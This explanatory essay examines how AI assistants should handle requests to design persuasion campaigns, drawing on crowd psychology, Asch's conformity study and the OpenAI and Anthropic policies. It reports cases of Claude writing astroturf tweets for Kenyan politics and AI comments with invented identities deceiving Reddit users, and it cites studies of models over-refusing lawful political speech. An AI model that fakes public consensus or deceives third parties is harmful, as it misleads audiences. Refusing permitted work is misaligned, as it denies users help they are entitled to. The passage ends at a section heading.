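# Where an AI assistant should draw the line when asked to design audience psychology campaigns

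## What audience psychology campaigns are and what an assistant is asked to do

An audience psychology campaign is a planned set of messages that uses knowledge of how groups think and feel to change what an audience believes or does. A shop's emails before Christmas, a political party's leaflets and a health department's posters about measles can all be examples. Companies, parties and public bodies ran such campaigns long before chatbots existed, but their staff can now hand much of the work to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that write and plan in answer to typed requests. The assistant can sort the audience into groups, choose the emotional appeal and write forty versions of the message in a morning.

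Hardly anyone objects to all persuasion, which means any attempt, fair or unfair, to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. An assistant that declined all of it could not help with a job application. People disagree about which requests go too far. Some would let the user and the law decide. Others draw the line at deception, or at manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or impairs a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Others judge a request by whether it leaves the audience better or worse off, and some think that political targeting and mass-produced messages need limits of their own. Each position assumes something about how audiences think, and the oldest and most popular account of that comes from a book that present-day crowd researchers reject.

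### From Le Bon to Cialdini

In *The Crowd* (1895), the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued that a person who joins a crowd loses his conscious personality, acts on impulse and catches feelings from his neighbours as if by infection. He thought argument was wasted on people in this state, so a leader should assert a claim without proof, repeat it in the same words and let it spread by contagion. Le Bon thought advertisers already did this, since someone who has read a thousand times that a certain chocolate is the best ends up sure of it. He also thought a strong shared emotion could turn people scattered across a country into a crowd, which meant that anyone with a newspaper could use his theory. In the Social Science Space interview *Stephen Reicher on Crowd Psychology*, the social psychologist calls the book probably the most influential psychology text ever written and notes that Mussolini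 and Goebbels both cited it.

Edward Bernays, an American public relations adviser, built a business on the doctrine. In *Propaganda* (1928), he named Le Bon among his scientific authorities and asked whether someone who understood the group mind could control the masses without their knowing it. He thought recent practice had proved that this was possible, within limits. He advised sellers to work through the groups and leaders people already followed instead of appealing to buyers one by one. To sell bacon, a salesman using the old method would buy full-page adverts telling people to eat more of it. Bernays's new salesman would work out that doctors influence what people eat and suggest that they publicly call bacon wholesome. To sell pianos, he would stage an exhibition of music rooms by well-known decorators, invite a famous violinist to the opening and persuade architects to include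 music rooms in their plans. A family with a music room would then think of buying a piano, and the idea would seem to be their own.

Bernays offered little evidence that any of this worked. He came closest with a soap-carving contest for Procter and Gamble, which drew about 500 entries in its first national round and more than 4,000 in its fourth, but those figures don't measure soap sales. He did set himself limits. He held that an adviser should refuse a dishonest client, a fraudulent product or an antisocial cause, and should label the material he sends out with its source. But the label goes to the newspaper editor, so a reader who follows her doctor's advice about bacon may never learn that a meat packer suggested it.

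Robert Cialdini, an American social psychologist, gave marketers much of the vocabulary they use today. In *Influence* (1984) he sorted the methods of salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers into six principles: reciprocity (people return favours), commitment and consistency (people stick to what they have said), social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. He later added a seventh, unity, the pull of a shared identity. Unlike Le Bon's people, who lose themselves in a mob, Cialdini's buyers use shortcuts that usually serve them well, such as trusting an expert or picking the busy restaurant, but a seller can trigger a shortcut when it serves them badly.

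Researchers who study crowds directly have dropped Le Bon's account altogether. Drury (2025), in *The Psychology of Crowd Behaviour*, reviews the work that replaced it, known as the social identity approach. On this view, people in a crowd shift from thinking of themselves as individuals to thinking of themselves as members of a group, and they still follow standards, but the group's rather than their own. The central evidence is Reicher's study of the 1980 riot in the St Pauls district of Bristol. When someone threw stones at the police, others quickly joined in. When someone threw a stone at a bus, people in the crowd criticised it and nobody copied it. If feeling spread by contagion, both acts should have spread. Drury classes "mob mentality" and contagion among the field's "zombie ideas", which survive any amount of refutation. *Crowds and COVID*, a book extract published by Social Science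 Space, traces Le Bon's mistake to his assumption that standards belong only to the individual self, so that losing the self means losing all standards. Reicher adds a political explanation in his interview, that the powerful described crowds as sick because they were afraid of them. This may be true, but the evidence against the theory is how the crowd in Bristol behaved, not the motives of the powerful.

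Findings about street riots do not fully apply to email lists, but they do undercut the argument that any appeal to a group works by stopping its members from reasoning. Drury reports that people who are thinking of themselves as group members are more open to messages that fit the group's norms. A campaigner can use that openness. Members can also check his message by asking whether it fits what the group stands for, although he can still lie to them about what the group does.

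### The main techniques

Most campaign plans use the same few techniques. Social proof is the tendency to take what others do or think as evidence of what to do or think, and a restaurant uses it when it seats its first guests in the window. Scarcity and deadlines make people act before a chance disappears, as when a hotel site announces that two rooms remain at tonight's price and the traveller books without looking at other hotels. The doctors praising bacon are an example of authority. Bernays gave an example of fear from his own decade, when the word "Bolshevik" was enough to scare people away from a proposal. A charity letter uses guilt when it compares the price of the reader's coffee with the price of a child's meals for a week.

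A football club appeals to group identity when it asks supporters to give blood because that is what its fans do. Targeting means choosing or shaping a message for a particular person or group based on their traits, as when a baby-food company posts coupons to new parents. Campaigns can combine it with any of the others. Targeting is also old. Bernays noted a directory of 22,128 American periodicals, with separate titles for hotel chefs, drug clerks and poultry dealers, and saw each readership as a way to reach a group. Writing a different message for each group now costs less.

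None of these is foul play in itself. The hotel may really have two rooms left.

### An experiment on going along with the majority

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described the best-known experiments on how majorities influence people's judgments. He seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and had them say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The wrong lines were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and people judging without pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. All but one of the students were working with the experimenter. In 12 of the 18 rounds, they all chose the same wrong line, and the remaining student, near the end of the row, answered after hearing most of them.

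Asch put 123 students from three colleges in that position. They gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave way, and some gave way nearly every time. He then varied the size of the majority. A single opponent produced errors in only 3.6% of answers, two opponents in 13.6% and three in 31.8%. Adding more opponents after that made little difference: seven produced errors in 37.1% of answers and fifteen in 31.2%. Breaking the unanimity mattered much more. One partner who answered truthfully cut the errors to a quarter. Errors fell to 9% even when the partner's answer was further from the truth than the majority's.

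In interviews afterwards, some students said they had concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Some had gone along so as not to spoil the results, and others because they saw their disagreement as a defect in themselves that they had to hide. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done it. These motives matter when applying the 36.8% figure to advertising, because the students had to speak in front of the people they were contradicting, while a shopper who reads at home that her neighbours are all buying a coat has nobody to be embarrassed in front of. Asch had also arranged the false majority, so the figure measures how an invented consensus can affect a person's stated judgment of a plain fact. Students resisted the majority in nearly two thirds of their answers, and Asch himself warned against concluding that people submit uncritically to suggestion or that a campaigner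 can sell any idea regardless of its merits.

### Three requests

Suppose three people write to an assistant on the same morning.

The owner of a clothes shop wants to clear her winter coats and asks for a web page with a countdown clock and the lines "only 3 left" and "everyone in your town is buying". These use a deadline, scarcity and social proof. She does not mention whether the sale ends when the clock runs out, how many coats are in stock, or whether anyone in the town has bought one. Some readers will discount "everyone" as sales talk because it cannot be literally true, but "only 3 left" sounds like a count. If it is false, a shopper may rush to buy a coat she would otherwise have thought about for a day.

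The second request comes from the organiser of a ballot campaign, who wants a list of voters divided by what they fear, with a message for each group. Older people who worry about burglary might get one letter and parents who worry about class sizes another. The campaign would use fear and targeting, and probably some group identity. Every sentence in every letter could be accurate. The result of the vote will bind people whichever letter they received, and even if they received none.

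The third request comes from a health department that wants to use social norms and fear to persuade hesitant parents in its area to vaccinate their children against measles. Using social norms, the public health term for social proof, means telling parents that most families around them vaccinate. The fear comes from describing what measles can do to a child. Most people will like this request more than the other two because the department is trying to prevent a dangerous disease and isn't selling a product, but it is asking for much the same tools. The claim that most local parents vaccinate could also be false if many parents in the district are hesitant.

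### The user and the absent audience

All three requests serve the user and aim to change the minds of people outside the conversation. The more familiar worry about AI and manipulation is that an assistant will manipulate its own user, as it would if it told the shop owner, without any grounds, that she must publish tonight or lose her customers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, rules this out by default and gives false urgency as an example. It treats helping a user influence other people as a separate matter. Its honesty rules cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts. A persuasive essay written on request doesn't break them, because Claude and the user both know it isn't a sincere assertion. Whether Claude should help a user deceive or manipulate someone else depends on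 the harm it would do.

If the assistant writes "only 3 left", it has not lied to the shop owner, because she knows what is in her stockroom. The shopper doesn't know the stock, never saw the request, cannot question the assistant and has agreed to nothing. Askell and colleagues count consent among the factors that affect how much weight a harm should get, but their example is a user who wants information that could hurt only himself, whereas the ballot organiser cannot consent on behalf of his voters.

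The assistant may be less responsible for what the public reads because the shop owner can check, edit or discard the page, and she decides whether to publish it. Askell and colleagues generally regard harm done directly as worse than harm that comes about through another person's free choice, and compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Adults also know that adverts are trying to sell them something. The rival views disagree largely about how far these points excuse the assistant. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI promises not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and does not restrict the promise to people taking part in the conversation. The organiser's forty letters are certainly targeted, but it is harder to say whether they are manipulative.

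The boundary between user and audience can also move. If the shop installs the assistant on its website as a sales chatbot, the shopper becomes the user. An assistant that falsely tells her three coats remain is then deceiving the person it is talking to, and Askell and colleagues do not let a business order that. The claim is the same as before, except that she reads it in a chat window instead of on a banner. Someone who would forbid it in the chat but allow it on the banner needs to explain why that difference matters. One possible reason is that people trust a conversation partner in a way they do not trust a banner.

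### What an assistant can answer

An assistant can respond to the coat page request in five ways. It can do what the owner asked. It can do it with changes, setting the clock to the real end of the sale and linking the stock line to the shop's inventory so that "only 3 left" appears only when it is true. It can ask a question first, most obviously how many coats she has. It can do part of the job, such as the clock and the stock line but not the line about the town. Or it can decline the whole page.

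Asking the user looks like the mildest of these options, but the assistant cannot check the reply. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining the same message arriving from a thousand different users. Among a thousand shop owners who ask for "only 3 left", some have three coats and some have three hundred, and those with three hundred can lie about it. Asking still does some good, because an owner who copied the phrase from a rival's website without thinking may now count the stock, and one who lies takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. A question could do much more for the health department, since the local vaccination rate determines whether the social norms message can be used at all. It would do less for the ballot campaign, whose organiser has already said what he wants.

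An assistant that changes a task or does only part of it should make clear to the user what it has left out, though it need not always give its reasons. Askell and colleagues object to an assistant that quietly hands over a weaker version and lets the user believe it is the best available. If the assistant softened the organiser's letters without telling him, it would be deceiving its own user to protect the voters.

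Declining also has drawbacks. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or for "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as it safely can. If an assistant over-refuses, meaning it declines a request that the policy, properly read, allows, the shop owner would have to write her own page, which she could do in ten minutes. But a small health department with no writer on staff might send out nothing, or send a leaflet that no hesitant parent finishes reading.

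## The view that the user and the law should decide

Defenders of this view think an assistant should help with any lawful campaign as well as it can. They argue that the campaigner is responsible for the message, adults in the audience can judge it for themselves, and courts and regulators deal with people who break the law. The assistant can still warn the user about a legal risk or a weak argument, as a good copywriter would, but it shouldn't turn work down because it dislikes the product, the cause or the appeal to fear. Defenders worry that such refusals could leave a health department, for example, without a leaflet.

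### Free expression and the companies' rules

The ballot organiser has a right to argue for his side, and campaigners have long relied on printers and designers to help them do it. FIRE, an American free speech group, argues that AI is another tool for expression and that the First Amendment protects it. But the First Amendment restrains the US government and doesn't give anyone a right to use a private company's software. Defenders of this view therefore also need a moral argument, and they base it on how few companies supply the leading models. SpeechMap, a research project that tracks how models handle controversial requests, says AI models are becoming infrastructure for public speech. A refusal trained into a popular model affects everyone who asks it for something similar, whereas a customer turned away by one printer can try another.

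The companies' rules give some grounds for this worry. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, reviewed the terms of eight AI companies. Seven had rules on disinformation, but only four of those gave any guidance on what counts as disinformation, and none fully explained what harm the rule should prevent. The researchers also gave each company's model 64 lawful but controversial prompts. All the models except DeepSeek's were more likely to set out the arguments for a position than to write social media content promoting it, the kind of writing a campaign needs.

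For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems attacking governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people can criticise their rulers freely and 34% of requests about places that punish such criticism, even though the board sent every request from Australia. Nearly all the models that refused anything refused flyers more often than poems. Some refused to write flyers about leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote one about Donald Trump.

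Two of the ten models refused none of these requests. The board could not tell whether the pattern came from deliberate restrictions or from the training data, so it may not reflect anyone's preferences. Either way, an exile who wants flyers for a protest has no written policy to appeal against. Publishing the rules doesn't guarantee that the public shares them. OpenAI found that people agreed about 80% of the time with rankings of answers based on its Model Spec, and that disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

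### Who pays for over-refusal

A developer that wants to build on a playing field can pay an agency to write its campaign, while the residents who oppose it may have only a retired teacher with an evening to spare. If an assistant won't help the residents write a leaflet that plays on their neighbours' fear of traffic, the agency can still appeal to fear, but the residents will find that harder or impossible. A small charity or a shop with two staff would be at the same disadvantage.

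A refusal can also insult the person who gets it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. That tone may suit a harmful request, but the residents would have reason to resent it. Some assistants help but interfere with the result. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that five leading models, when asked for one side of a political question, added unrequested hedges or counterarguments in 27% to 42% of their answers. A campaigner has to remove these additions before printing.

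Outright refusal seems to be getting rarer, though. The same five models refused between 1% and 10% of the requests. An earlier study, summarised in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, found that most chatbots refused over 40% of its prompts. The tests used different prompts, so the size of the fall is uncertain. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two Claude models responded appropriately to at least 99.8% of 600 election prompts, half of them legitimate requests such as writing campaign material. Over-refusal still harms some people, but it is now unlikely to harm an ordinary campaigner in a free country.

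### Galbraith, Hayek and Arrington on advertising

The view also depends on audiences being able to look after themselves. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith doubted that consumers could. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), he argued that a rich society cannot justify ever more production by pointing to what people want, because producers create many of those wants through advertising and salesmanship. He called this the dependence effect. A hungry man wants food without seeing an advert for it, but if someone wants a second car only because a car maker's advertising made him want it, buying the car may leave him no better off than if he had never wanted it.

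The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He pointed out that people are born with very few wants, perhaps only for food, shelter and sex, and learn the rest from those around them. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody wrote them, yet that doesn't make literature unimportant. Hayek accepted that producers try to shape tastes, but denied that any one of them can determine what people want, since each competes with other sellers and with everything else that influences a person.

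Hayek's reply shows that a want can come from outside a person and still be worth satisfying, but not that every way of producing a want is acceptable, since a hypnotist's suggestion comes from outside too. In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), the philosopher Robert Arrington asked what it would mean for an advert to take away someone's autonomy. On his account, a desire is a person's own if she accepts it as hers on reflection. A man who sees an advert for hair dye and wants to look younger usually doesn't disown the wish. Arrington thought buying the dye could be rational even if the man knows little about its chemistry, because he knows enough about what he wants from it. The purchase is free if he would have held back given a good reason to. An advertiser controls him only if the advertiser intends him to buy and tries to secure all the conditions needed to make him do so. Most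 advertisers just hope to reach someone who already cares about his looks. Arrington concluded that advertising can control people but seldom does.

His first test has a weakness, because enough advertising might lead the man to approve of wanting to look younger, and then that approval would prove little. "Seldom" is also a claim about how people behave, which philosophy can't settle.

The larger difficulty is that these arguments defend creating wants but don't defend false statements of fact. A false "only 3 left" can mislead a shopper even if she wants a winter coat, is glad that she wants one and is able to walk away. Her experience of adverts helps her discount "the best coats in town" but not a false stock count. Hayek's point about competition applies fairly well to politics, since the other side campaigns too. But a voter who regrets a ballot result has to live under it and can't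 just go elsewhere, as a shopper can for her next coat.

### What OpenAI takes from this view

OpenAI has adopted part of this position in its Model Spec. Under the heading "Assume best intentions", OpenAI tells its models to presume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, to read an ambiguous request in its innocent sense, and to refuse only when the Model Spec's order of authority requires it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the right response is a structured plan that takes account of regulation and competition, rather than one that starts with ethical questions for the user to consider. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later revisions of the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to this rule.

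OpenAI gave its reasons in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own idea of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality" at a very broad level. So it sets few fixed rules and makes most of the others defaults that users can change. By default, models should not mislead third parties, but an explicit instruction can override this. The model must still work within the law, and a user who misleads people with its output may break OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI accepts that some answers will help the wrong person. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get an answer even though a thief could use it. The company treats what the thief does as human misuse and may act against his account.

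The tobacco example gives this view limited support because it concerns a business plan, which the founder and perhaps his bank will read. It doesn't address people who might start smoking, whom a campaign to make smoking look glamorous would reach. The best-intentions rule has a similar gap, because the shop owner can mean well and still give customers a wrong count of her coats. OpenAI also departs from this view on politics, where it bars its models from helping to manipulate the views of particular groups even if the law allows it.

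### Whether refusing achieves anything

Some defenders add that refusing is pointless, because the user can get the same help elsewhere. This is nearly true for the coat page, since the owner can type "only 3 left" herself. But in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi denies that everyone already has a model that will say whatever they ask for. He also thinks people exaggerate how close open models, which anyone can download and run, come to closed ones. The best open models now trail by some months, though that gap matters little for writing a leaflet. Thezvi argues that even if open models caught up, a company should still want its own model not to cause harm.

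An assistant's refusal matters more for bigger jobs. Anthropic tested whether its models could run an influence operation, a covert effort to sway opinion with fake personas and invented content, from start to finish. With the safeguards removed, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and both would still have needed a good deal of human direction. So in April 2026, someone looking for that kind of help could not get it from just any model.

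The time and effort an assistant saves matter even when the help is easy to find. Suppose three hundred of the thousand shop owners have full stockrooms, and half of those would drop the idea if they had to write the page themselves. Declining would prevent 150 false pages but annoy seven hundred honest owners. Connecting the low-stock line to the shop's inventory would stop most of the false pages without annoying them. Writing forty or four thousand different letters by hand is a more serious obstacle, so more people would give up.

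The availability argument is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about over-refusal. If good help is easy to find elsewhere, a refusal delays the playing-field residents by only a few minutes. But if a refusal can leave them without a leaflet, it can also leave some liars without one. And every company can assume that a user it refuses will go to a rival, which becomes true once all the companies accept it.

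### The law as a line

Many countries forbid sellers to mislead buyers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. EU law bans sellers from trying to rush buyers by falsely telling them that an offer will last only a very short time.

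US law treats political lies very differently. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to hold that a statement loses protection just because it is false. Federal courts have also struck down state laws against false campaign statements, including Ohio's in 2016. A candidate can still sue for defamation if he can prove the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and some states punish lies about when and where to vote. But a letter that lies about what a ballot measure would do to class sizes usually breaks no law.

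An assistant that used US law as its only line would therefore be stricter about false claims in a coat advertisement than in an election campaign, although a misled shopper risks only the price of a coat and the result of a vote binds everyone. The courts had a good reason to protect political falsehood, since officials with the power to punish it could use that power against their opponents. That is a reason not to prosecute people who lie in campaigns, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help them write their messages. Defenders of this view can reply that a company with hundreds of millions of users would also be dangerous as a judge of political truth. They are probably right about disputes such as what a tax will do to jobs, but their case is much weaker when a message gives the wrong polling date.

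The law can also forbid too much. When the Oversight Board asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro declined and cited the country's laws against insulting the monarch. In this case, the user's freedom conflicts with the law. Defenders of the view could say that only laws that respect free expression count, but then the assistant or its developer has to decide which laws those are, a decision the view was supposed to spare them. Current models handle such judgments poorly. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. Many of the rules came from landlords, employers and schools, so the figure is little direct evidence of how models handle campaign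 law.

### The three requests

On this view, the assistant writes the whole coat page. It assumes the owner has three coats left and reminds her that consumer law requires the countdown clock and the stock count to be true. "Everyone in your town is buying" can probably stay as obvious sales talk. If she mentions she has three hundred coats in the back, the assistant leaves out the stock count and writes the rest.

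On this view, the assistant would give the ballot organiser his list and his letters. It might warn him that a file of named voters sorted by their fears could break privacy law in much of Europe. In the United States, a strict defender of the view would also have the assistant write the false letter about class sizes if the organiser asked for it. Many people who like this view would not want the assistant to write that letter, and they would need some principle other than the law to explain why.

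On this view, the assistant should also write the health department's leaflet, including its appeal to fear. The argument from free expression is weakest for this user, because the department is part of the state and the right exists mainly to protect citizens from the state. The case for helping has to rest on the department's legal duty to protect public health and on parents' ability to judge what they read. If the leaflet falsely claimed that most parents in the district vaccinate, consumer law probably wouldn't prohibit it, because the department isn't selling anything.

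## The view that the line is deception

People who would leave most campaigns to the user and the law, but who object to the false letter about class sizes, can add a rule that the assistant must not help deceive the audience. A campaign deceives people when it deliberately gives them a false belief about the facts, about who is speaking or about how many people agree. The assistant may still help with any other psychological technique, so the ballot organiser can frighten his voters and the shop owner can hurry her customers, as long as what they say is true.

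The case for drawing the line at deception is that people cope better with pressure than with false information. A voter who gets a frightening letter about burglary can look up the figures, read the other side's leaflet or decide that she isn't worried. If the figures are false, thinking harder about them won't help her. The assistant also doesn't have to judge causes, because it can assess whether a letter is true without assessing whether the ballot measure is good. And the rule protects voters as well as shoppers, whereas American law mostly leaves voters unprotected from deception.

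### Why fake agreement matters most

Lying about facts requires no knowledge of psychology. Lies about how many people agree are more central to an audience psychology campaign, because they exploit social proof, a habit that usually serves people well.

Suppose a visitor is choosing between two restaurants and has no idea which is better. She sees eight locals eating in the first and two in the second. Assume that each local chose separately and that locals pick the better restaurant 60% of the time. Each diner in the first restaurant multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each diner in the second divides them by 1.5. The first restaurant has six more diners, so the odds are 1.5 to the sixth power, or about 11 to 1, which is a 92% chance. Now suppose its owner paid six of the eight diners to sit there. Only two locals chose each restaurant, so the chance that the first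 is better is 50%.

The visitor reasoned correctly in both cases. Real visitors don't do this calculation, and real diners follow one another in, so a genuine crowd is weaker evidence than 92% suggests. But it is still evidence, and the owner has falsified it. The visitor could protect herself by ignoring how busy restaurants are, but then she would lose what the honest diners could have told her, and a rival who had filled his tables fairly would lose her business.

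Astroturfing, or passing off an organised campaign as the spontaneous view of ordinary people, does the same thing on a larger scale. Fifty accounts run by one man provide no more evidence than one account would, even if each has a different name and photograph.

### Anthropic's rules on fake speakers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, its rules for what customers may do with its models, has a section on deceptive campaigns and artificial activity that follows this view closely. Users may not create fake personas, accounts, media outlets or organisations, or impersonate real ones, to mislead people about where a message comes from, how widely a view is held or whether they are talking to a human. The examples include astroturfing, fake reviews, bots that claim to be human and sockpuppets (accounts that one person runs under several names). The ban depends on the purpose, so inventing a restaurant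 critic for a novel is still allowed.

Users also may not hide or misrepresent who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, officials or other decision-makers. Bernays's bacon campaign, which didn't name the meat packer behind it, would probably break this rule. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company had closed, describes a more serious case. One user, whom the company linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, had Claude write testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The user made sure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Even if the speeches were accurate, they would have misled the council about who was behind them.

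The ban on networks of fake outlets is meant to protect readers who try to check what they read. Anthropic traced about 70 invented local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. The network took different political sides, apparently to suit whoever was paying. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A reader who compared two of the sites would have thought she had two independent sources.

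A newer rule extends this to machines. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic now forbids users to plant content with a false origin in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers. For example, a shopper might ask a chatbot which coat is warmest and get an answer based on five websites she never sees, all secretly run by one shop. Anthropic also forbids users to build tools for deceptive campaigns or to sell such campaigns as a service, so a programmer can't get round the rules by building the tool and leaving the posting to his client.

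Anthropic addresses false statements of fact under other headings. It bans false or misleading information in political contexts, including information about policies, and that ban covers the letter about class sizes. It doesn't mention stock counts, but its ban on illegal activity would include a false "only 3 left" claim wherever consumer law forbids it.

Anthropic treats AI authorship more leniently than sponsorship. A chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI, and users may not send voters mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin. But a leaflet that Claude helped to write needs no label. Until November 2026, anyone who automatically generated and published content had to disclose the use of AI and have a person review the content, but Rijo reports that Anthropic has dropped this requirement. This leniency is compatible with the deception view, because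 readers of a health department's leaflet want to know whether the department stands behind it, and few care who wrote it. On the same view, a letter that begins "I'm a mother of three and I live on your street" deceives readers unless it comes from a real person who fits that description.

### From banning campaigns to banning deception

Anthropic first drew a different line. From 15 September 2023, its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from political advocacy and lobbying and from creating targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums. From 6 June 2024, its *Usage Policy* (2024) applied a similar ban to everyone, so nobody could use Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position. That ruled out even a single honest letter for the ballot organiser, or a leaflet for the residents trying to save their playing field. Both versions also banned deceptive reviews.

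On 15 September 2025, the company narrowed its ban to allow honest advocacy, but still prohibited targeting voters based on their individual profiles. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published a month earlier, defended the old ban as appropriate while nobody knew how AI-written content would affect democracy, but users had complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. According to Rijo, the targeting ban ended on 12 November 2026, when the current policy took effect. The current policy also combined the rules against fake speakers, previously scattered across several sections, into one section that covers deception "whether political or commercial", according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*.

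A ban on a whole subject is easier to apply than a ban on deception, because an assistant can recognise an election leaflet without knowing whether it is true. But it stops far more honest people than dishonest ones. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that requests breaking the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations in a recent week. A subject ban also does nothing about people who use the same deceptive tactics to promote shops.

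### Fifty tweets at a time

One of the users Anthropic removed did both. This person had Claude write tweets about Kenyan politics in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up ahead of the 2027 election. The user chose the topics, talking points and hashtags. Claude turned them into tweets of the right length and, in several sessions, added a button for copying the whole batch.

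The same person, under the name "Elkins Marketer", used the template word for word to advertise Kenyan retail brands. In one job, a promotional announcement became a series of casual tweets, with a link in every fifth tweet.

The minister may well have stopped the price rise. Someone checking those tweets one at a time might have found no errors, because the lie was in how many people seemed pleased. An assistant that looked only for false statements would have written the tweets. The deception view objects to the tweets about the minister and the tweets for the shops for the same reason.

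The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also forbids buying or selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes. A business that knowingly breaks the rule can face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. A shop may still ask real customers for reviews and reward them, as long as the reward doesn't depend on what they say. An American marketer who had Claude invent 50 delighted customers would be taking a serious legal risk, but this rule wouldn't apply if he had it invent voters instead.

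Anthropic found no sign that the Kenyan tweets reached anyone beyond the fake accounts and the local influencers who shared them, and it put the campaign in the lowest of six categories of reach. The case is therefore no evidence that fake crowds change minds. Defenders of the deception view would still want Claude to refuse, because neither Claude nor the user can know in advance which campaigns will fail. Claude wrote the tweets, however, and Anthropic found the account only after a tip from OpenAI.

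Claude had the information it needed to refuse. An assistant usually can't tell whether a stock count is true, but an instruction to make one person's 50 posts look spontaneous describes the deception. Being able to recognize deception from the request is a practical advantage of the view, though users can learn to leave the instruction out. The people behind an election platform aimed at Malaysia reworded their requests when Claude refused them.

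Without the instruction, a request for 50 posts can be innocent. The ballot organiser might want samples for 50 real volunteers to adapt and post under their own names. The wording would be partly his, as with a petition, but the posts would not inflate the number of supporters. The assistant could write the samples and suggest that the volunteers mention their link to the campaign. The organiser would be wise to explain what the posts are for, because Rijo notes that Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous policy referred to Anthropic learning of one.

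### Invented lives on Reddit

To study persuasion, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to deceive people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers' accounts were active from November 2024 to March 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Some replies also drew on the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from their past posts.

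In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers later decided not to publish.

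The forum's moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. That is a fair point, although a test on old posts can't show whether a real person would have changed her mind.

A reader of Retraction Watch raised a better objection, that comments persuade through their content and everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. Who wrote an argument does matter less when anyone can check its premises. But a pseudonym only withholds a name, whereas "I work at a domestic violence shelter" gave readers a false reason to believe what followed. An AI account with no invented life would still have deceived members, though less, because they came to the forum to argue with other people and its rules banned AI comments.

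The damage may also spread beyond those who read the comments. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would keep trusting that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A real shelter worker who posts there is now less likely to be believed.

### Selective truth, chosen deadlines and grief

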